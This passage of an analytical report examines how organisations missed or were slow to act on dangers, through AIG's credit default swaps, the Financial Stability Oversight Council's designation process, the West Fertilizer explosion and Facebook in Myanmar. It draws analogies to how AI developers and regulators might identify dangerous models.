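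*Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (Tripsas, 2009) studies the whole life of one technology company. Tripsas worked with the company for ten years, until a much larger competitor bought it, according to strategy+business' *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution*. The company thought of itself as a digital photography business and nearly missed the chance to sell digital storage for other uses.

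Tripsas gives two reasons why a technology that doesn't fit a company's identity causes trouble. People notice and interpret events in ways that agree with what they think the company is, so they may miss the technology's importance. If they do see it, they find it hard to change course, because the old identity is part of the company's routines and of what customers and investors expect. Kuaishou's engineers may have interpreted a result to fit their company's identity when they took their recommender's high score for general abilities simply as good news.

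These studies are good evidence that identity can affect what people notice, but each covers a single organisation, so they can't show how often it does. They also can't separate the effect of identity from that of financial incentives. The Port Authority, for example, also had a financial reason to regard homelessness as somebody else's job. The company Tripsas studied nearly missed an opportunity rather than a danger, although identity could plausibly cause a company to miss either.

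### AIG's $80 billion of swaps

American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurance company. At the end of 2007 it had about $1 trillion in assets and operated in 130 countries. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products held about a tenth of those assets and dealt in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

Between 2003 and 2005 the subsidiary sold most of its credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays the seller a regular fee to cover any losses on a set of loans or bonds. The swaps that later ruined AIG covered bundles of debt backed mainly by American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. AIG had to pay only if losses passed a fixed amount, which bankers considered extremely unlikely.

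A swap is a lot like insurance, except that the seller may have to hand over money when a default merely starts to look more likely, whereas a home insurer doesn't have to when a house starts to look more likely to burn down. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for protection on $1 billion of mortgage debt. If the market price of the debt falls by 20%, the contract might entitle the bank to $200 million in collateral immediately, although nobody has defaulted. If all of AIG's swaps had worked like this, a 20% fall would have forced it to hand over about $16 billion in cash.

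In December 2005, almost three years before AIG collapsed, the subsidiary decided to stop selling these swaps because mortgage lenders were becoming careless about whom they lent to. But it kept the $80 billion of obligations and commitments it already had. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers had been ignorant of the terms and risks of this exposure.

### Who supervised AIG

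The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mostly oversaw savings banks, supervised AIG as a group because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. Finn (2010) explained the arrangement to a congressional panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. As one of the agency's regional directors, he had good reason to defend it.

The savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets when Finn testified, about a thousandth of what the whole group had held in 2007. According to Finn, the law directed his agency mainly to protect that bank and its depositors. The agency could examine the rest of the group, but it had no mandate to assess whether AIG might endanger the economy. State and foreign regulators supervised the insurance companies. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that earlier deregulation had barred the states from regulating the swaps, even though they resembled insurance. Regulators in more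 than 100 countries each supervised some part of AIG, but none was responsible for overseeing the danger that the whole group posed to everyone else.

Finn's agency did criticise the subsidiary. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in how the subsidiary tested its positions against bad conditions and kept records of complex deals. In early 2007 it advised AIG to reconsider the assumptions in its financial models because the subprime market was worsening. In March 2008 it lowered AIG's rating. The inquiry commission, however, rejected the general view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system, and concluded that they had often chosen not to use it.

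Until June 2007, AIG's models showed only a remote risk of loss, even in the worst case. The next month, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion in collateral, according to The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss*, though Goldman later reduced its demands. In August, Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario "that would see us losing one dollar in any of those transactions", according to the Lowy Institute.

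Cassano stood by this in 2010. Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010) reports his explanation that he had not expected real economic losses, as distinct from losses on paper. He may well have been sincere, and prosecutors decided not to charge him with fraud. But he was considering whether the borrowers would eventually default, as an insurer would. AIG ran out of cash because falling prices entitled its customers to collateral long before anyone knew whether the borrowers would default. Some of AIG's mortgage investments also lost principal, so he was partly wrong even about defaults.

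On 15 September 2008 the credit rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for more collateral than the subsidiary could supply. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80%. It eventually pledged up to $182 billion, according to Business Insurance's *Goldman defends its collateral calls to AIG*. By mid-2010 it had spent $132 billion, and congressional analysts expected a net loss of $36 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG exec defends his actions*. The government later sold its shares and reported an overall profit.

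Although a subsidiary that had strayed from insurance caused some of AIG's trouble, a large part came from the group's core insurance business, as Peirce describes in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*. AIG's insurance companies lent out securities they owned in return for cash, which they had to repay or renew about every two weeks. They put much of that cash into mortgage securities that would take far longer to pay out. This programme had $90 billion in assets at its peak, and the insurers' own regulators, the supervisors who knew the business best, had approved the agreements behind it.

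### When an outside body does the noticing

In August 2008, weeks before the rescue, the New York Fed set up a team to study how AIG and GE Capital funded themselves, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. GE Capital was the finance arm of General Electric, a company known mostly for jet engines and light bulbs. Congress wanted someone to look at such companies much earlier, so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary.

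The council can designate a financial company that isn't a bank if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, even if the company disagrees or has never considered the question. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary's, and places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter requirements.

In 2012 the council adopted a process with three stages. It began with simple arithmetic. A company went on to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met any one of these conditions:

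- investors held at least $30 billion of credit default swaps that would pay out if the company defaulted;
- it owed at least $3.5 billion on derivatives;
- it had at least $20 billion of debt;
- its assets were at least 15 times its equity;
- its debt due within a year came to at least 10% of its assets.

Next, the council studied the company using public information and whatever other regulators knew. It asked the company for detailed information only in the last stage. If it then proposed to designate the company, the company could ask for a hearing before the final vote and could challenge the decision in court.

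In 2007, AIG had 20 times the minimum assets and would have passed the first stage easily. The council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned its designation. The council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed the distress and considered only its effects. Collyer also ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

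The council's position was reasonable if the aim was to prepare for disasters that nobody expects. In 2006 most people would not have called AIG vulnerable, and AIG's own models would have supported that judgment. But MetLife's complaint was also fair, because almost any very large company looks dangerous if a regulator simply assumes that it fails.

The council rewrote its guidance in 2019. It dropped the numerical first stage and said it would try to address risky activities across a whole industry before singling out a company. It would designate a company only after weighing the likelihood of distress and comparing costs with benefits. In November 2023 it removed the requirements to assess likelihood and compare costs with benefits, along with the preference for addressing activities first, but it did not restore the numerical stage. The 2023 guidance has two stages, and a company gets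 at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on moving it to the second. By the time that guidance came out, no company was still designated. The council had released GE Capital in 2016, after General Electric sold most of that unit's business, followed by AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

The European Commission has a similar power over AI, because it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the developer hasn't notified the Commission. A developer that disagreed would probably argue much as MetLife did. But the financial council had a great advantage in finding companies, because large financial firms publish audited accounts and its staff could do most of the first stage from those. AI developers rarely publish their training compute, and a company that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities has no results for a regulator to find.

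### West Fertilizer and the form it never filed

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser, seed, pesticides and fencing to farmers around West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. On the evening of 17 April 2013, its fertiliser building caught fire. Volunteer firefighters arrived, and about 20 minutes after the first reports of the fire, the ammonium nitrate inside exploded. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site. These figures come from *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

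The building held between 40 and 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode if it is hot, confined or contaminated. About 30 tons of it exploded. Another 100 tons sat outside in a railcar. The board thought the wooden storage bins had probably contaminated the fertiliser as they burned, and that the lack of sprinklers had plausibly contributed to the explosion. When the board finished its report in January 2016, investigators still didn't know whether the fire had been caused by faulty wiring, a golf cart or arson. That May the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that somebody had set it deliberately.

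Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had required companies to report if they held more than set amounts of any of 322 chemicals. A company filled in an online form, and the department used it to decide whether the site needed a security plan. The board compared West's stock of up to 120,000 pounds with a threshold of 2,000 pounds:

120,000 ÷ 2,000 = 60

West held about 60 times the amount and had never filed. The department learned that the company had ammonium nitrate when it blew up.

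West doesn't seem to have been hiding its stock of ammonium nitrate. It had told local authorities in another official filing that it kept up to 270 tons, according to the board's findings, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2016). Nothing suggests that those authorities used the information to plan for an accident.

More probably, nobody there realised that an anti-terrorism rule applied to a shop that sold supplies to farmers. The rule was also unclear because it had three thresholds for ammonium nitrate, 400, 2,000 and 5,000 pounds, depending on its composition and packaging. In 2008 the department gave farmers extra time to report. The extension didn't cover distributors like West, but a company whose customers were nearly all farmers could easily have believed that it did. Employees also knew little about a separate federal workplace standard on storing ammonium nitrate, as did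 some of the officials responsible for it, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016).

Another rule exempted West because it counted as a retailer. The company stored 34,000 pounds of ammonia, more than three times the amount at which federal workplace rules normally require a thorough study of hazards. But those rules exempted "retail facilities", which officials took to include any business that earned more than half its income from end users, such as farmers. In 2015 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces the rules, narrowed the exemption to ordinary retailers. The fertiliser industry said the change would affect more than 3,800 sites. A federal appeals court threw out the change the next year because the agency had skipped the required public consultation.

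West studied the dangers of ammonia for the Environmental Protection Agency. Its 2011 plan listed toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion, and it didn't have to cover ammonium nitrate. The company had therefore considered a catastrophe at its site, but not the kind that happened. A software company that carefully tests its model for toxic language but never tests whether it helps with cyberattacks is in much the same position.

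Outsiders had several chances to notice. One insurer inspected the site and dropped West for failing to fix safety problems, but its surveys left out the hazards of ammonium nitrate. The next insurer doesn't appear to have inspected the site itself. It covered West for $1 million, and insured losses came to around $230 million. The town had also grown towards the site, which would have made the business much more dangerous even if its stock had stayed the same. In 1972 the land where an apartment block and homes later stood was still open, and when the site exploded in 2013, a school was 552 feet away.

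Filing the form might not have saved anyone. The department's rule was about terrorism and theft, so an inspector might have recommended only security measures, such as a better fence. The board thought an inspector might have noticed how the company stored the fertiliser, or that a visit might have drawn in the local police and emergency services. Both are plausible but hard to prove. Congress let the department's authority for the programme lapse in July 2023.

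Only two manufacturers made fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in the United States, so the department had a simple way to find companies like West. It could have compared the manufacturers' customers with its own list of filings, and it would probably have noticed West. Cloud providers and chipmakers have similar records showing which companies have enough processors for a very large training run, and some of those companies may never have read an AI law.

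### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2016 Mark Zuckerberg told students in Rome that Facebook was "a tech company, not a media company". The distinction mattered in Myanmar, where most people had only recently come online and Facebook was the main source of news for many of its users. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

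People used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission later described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective.

Facebook had received warnings about hate speech in Myanmar for years. Reuters reported in August 2018 that a documentary maker, Aela Callan, had met a senior executive to discuss the problem in November 2013. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in the country, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the company risked playing the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters found that early that year only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

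The company's software couldn't make up for the shortage. Many people in Myanmar typed Burmese in Zawgyi, a system that doesn't follow the international standard for encoding text, which made it harder for automatic tools to find harmful posts. In the last quarter of 2017, just after the worst violence, Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar and relied on reports for nearly all the rest. That percentage leaves out posts Facebook never acted on, so it could have been high even if most of the hate speech stayed up.

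In 2018 Facebook commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit consultancy, to study the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR worked from May to September and interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf BSR's conclusion that, before that year, Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence".

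By then the company had a dedicated team for Myanmar and 99 reviewers who were native speakers of its languages, roughly one for every 200,000 users. It was finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on before anyone reported it. It had also begun removing false information that could lead to imminent violence. A company of Facebook's size could have afforded the technology and staff for all of this several years earlier.

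Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's assessment "anodyne" and argued that journalists had taken it for more of an admission than it was. BSR stressed that Facebook alone couldn't fix Myanmar's laws or its ethnic tensions, and its *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* described the people inciting violence as a minority of users. Both points are true, but a platform can do a lot of harm through a minority of its users if it shows their posts to millions of others. The assessment was more useful about the future. In it, BSR considered what might go wrong in the 2020 election and as Facebook introduced new products. Facebook could have considered what might go wrong before it became so popular in the country.

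Facebook's idea of itself probably explains only part of this. A company can see itself accurately and still neglect a danger because the people at risk live far away and bring in little revenue. Facebook already had rules against hate speech and paid people around the world to enforce them, so its managers knew that moderation was part of their job, but they had put very little of it into Myanmar. Callan told Reuters that the people she met seemed interested mainly in connecting more users.

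### Who noticed, and how late

| Organisation | Who raised the problem | What they saw | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Authority | Its own managers, then the press and public | Homeless people in its buildings, then criticism of evictions | Five years until it set up a central team |
| AIG | Staff at the subsidiary, then the supervisor and Goldman Sachs | Careless lending, then falling prices | Staff stopped selling almost three years before the rescue, but AIG kept the swaps |
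| West Fertilizer | Nobody in time | The explosion | Six years after the reporting rule began |
| Facebook | Callan, Madden and other outsiders | Hate speech in a country with a history of ethnic violence | More than four years until it had a dedicated team |

West comes closest to a company that didn't know about the danger. At the other three, somebody had the information, but the organisation still did little for years. The Port Authority thought the problem was others' responsibility. AIG's top managers didn't understand what its traders had already begun to worry about. Facebook's executives listened to the warnings but left the number of reviewers at two. Looking only for unknown dangers would have prevented at most one of these failures.

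An AI company has some advantages over all of these organizations. It can test a model before release, and the quickest tests take an afternoon. AIG could have worked out what a fall in mortgage prices would cost it, but nobody could have checked the answer with a small-scale experiment. Once somebody asked what Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software could do, the company found out overnight.

In other ways, an AI company is in a worse position. Anyone who looks can see homeless people, hateful posts or a heap of fertiliser, but a model's ability to plan a cyberattack may stay hidden until somebody gives it the right task. The weight of ammonium nitrate also indicates how big an explosion could be much better than training compute indicates how dangerous a model could be. And the Port Authority took five years to organise a response, while Cursor went from its first agent model to helping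 build Grok 4.5 in just over eight months. If an AI company took five years to respond, several generations of models would have come out by then.

These cases can't show how often companies notice a danger in time, because they are famous for going badly, and accident boards don't investigate the accidents that companies prevent. Judging from West alone could be misleading, because hundreds of other farm businesses had worked out that the rule applied to them. According to the Chemical Safety Board, 1,351 American sites had reported holding ammonium nitrate above the department's thresholds by March 2014, and about 620 of them (46%) kept it for agriculture. Some of these businesses may have filed only because they had read about West.

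Nobody knows how many should have filed. If there were 700 such farm businesses, nearly nine in ten complied, and West was a rare exception. If there were 6,000, only about one in ten did. The evidence on AI has the same gap. A carmaker that tests its model and finds nothing alarming has no particular reason to tell anyone, so even if companies usually notice in time, outsiders might see little evidence of it.
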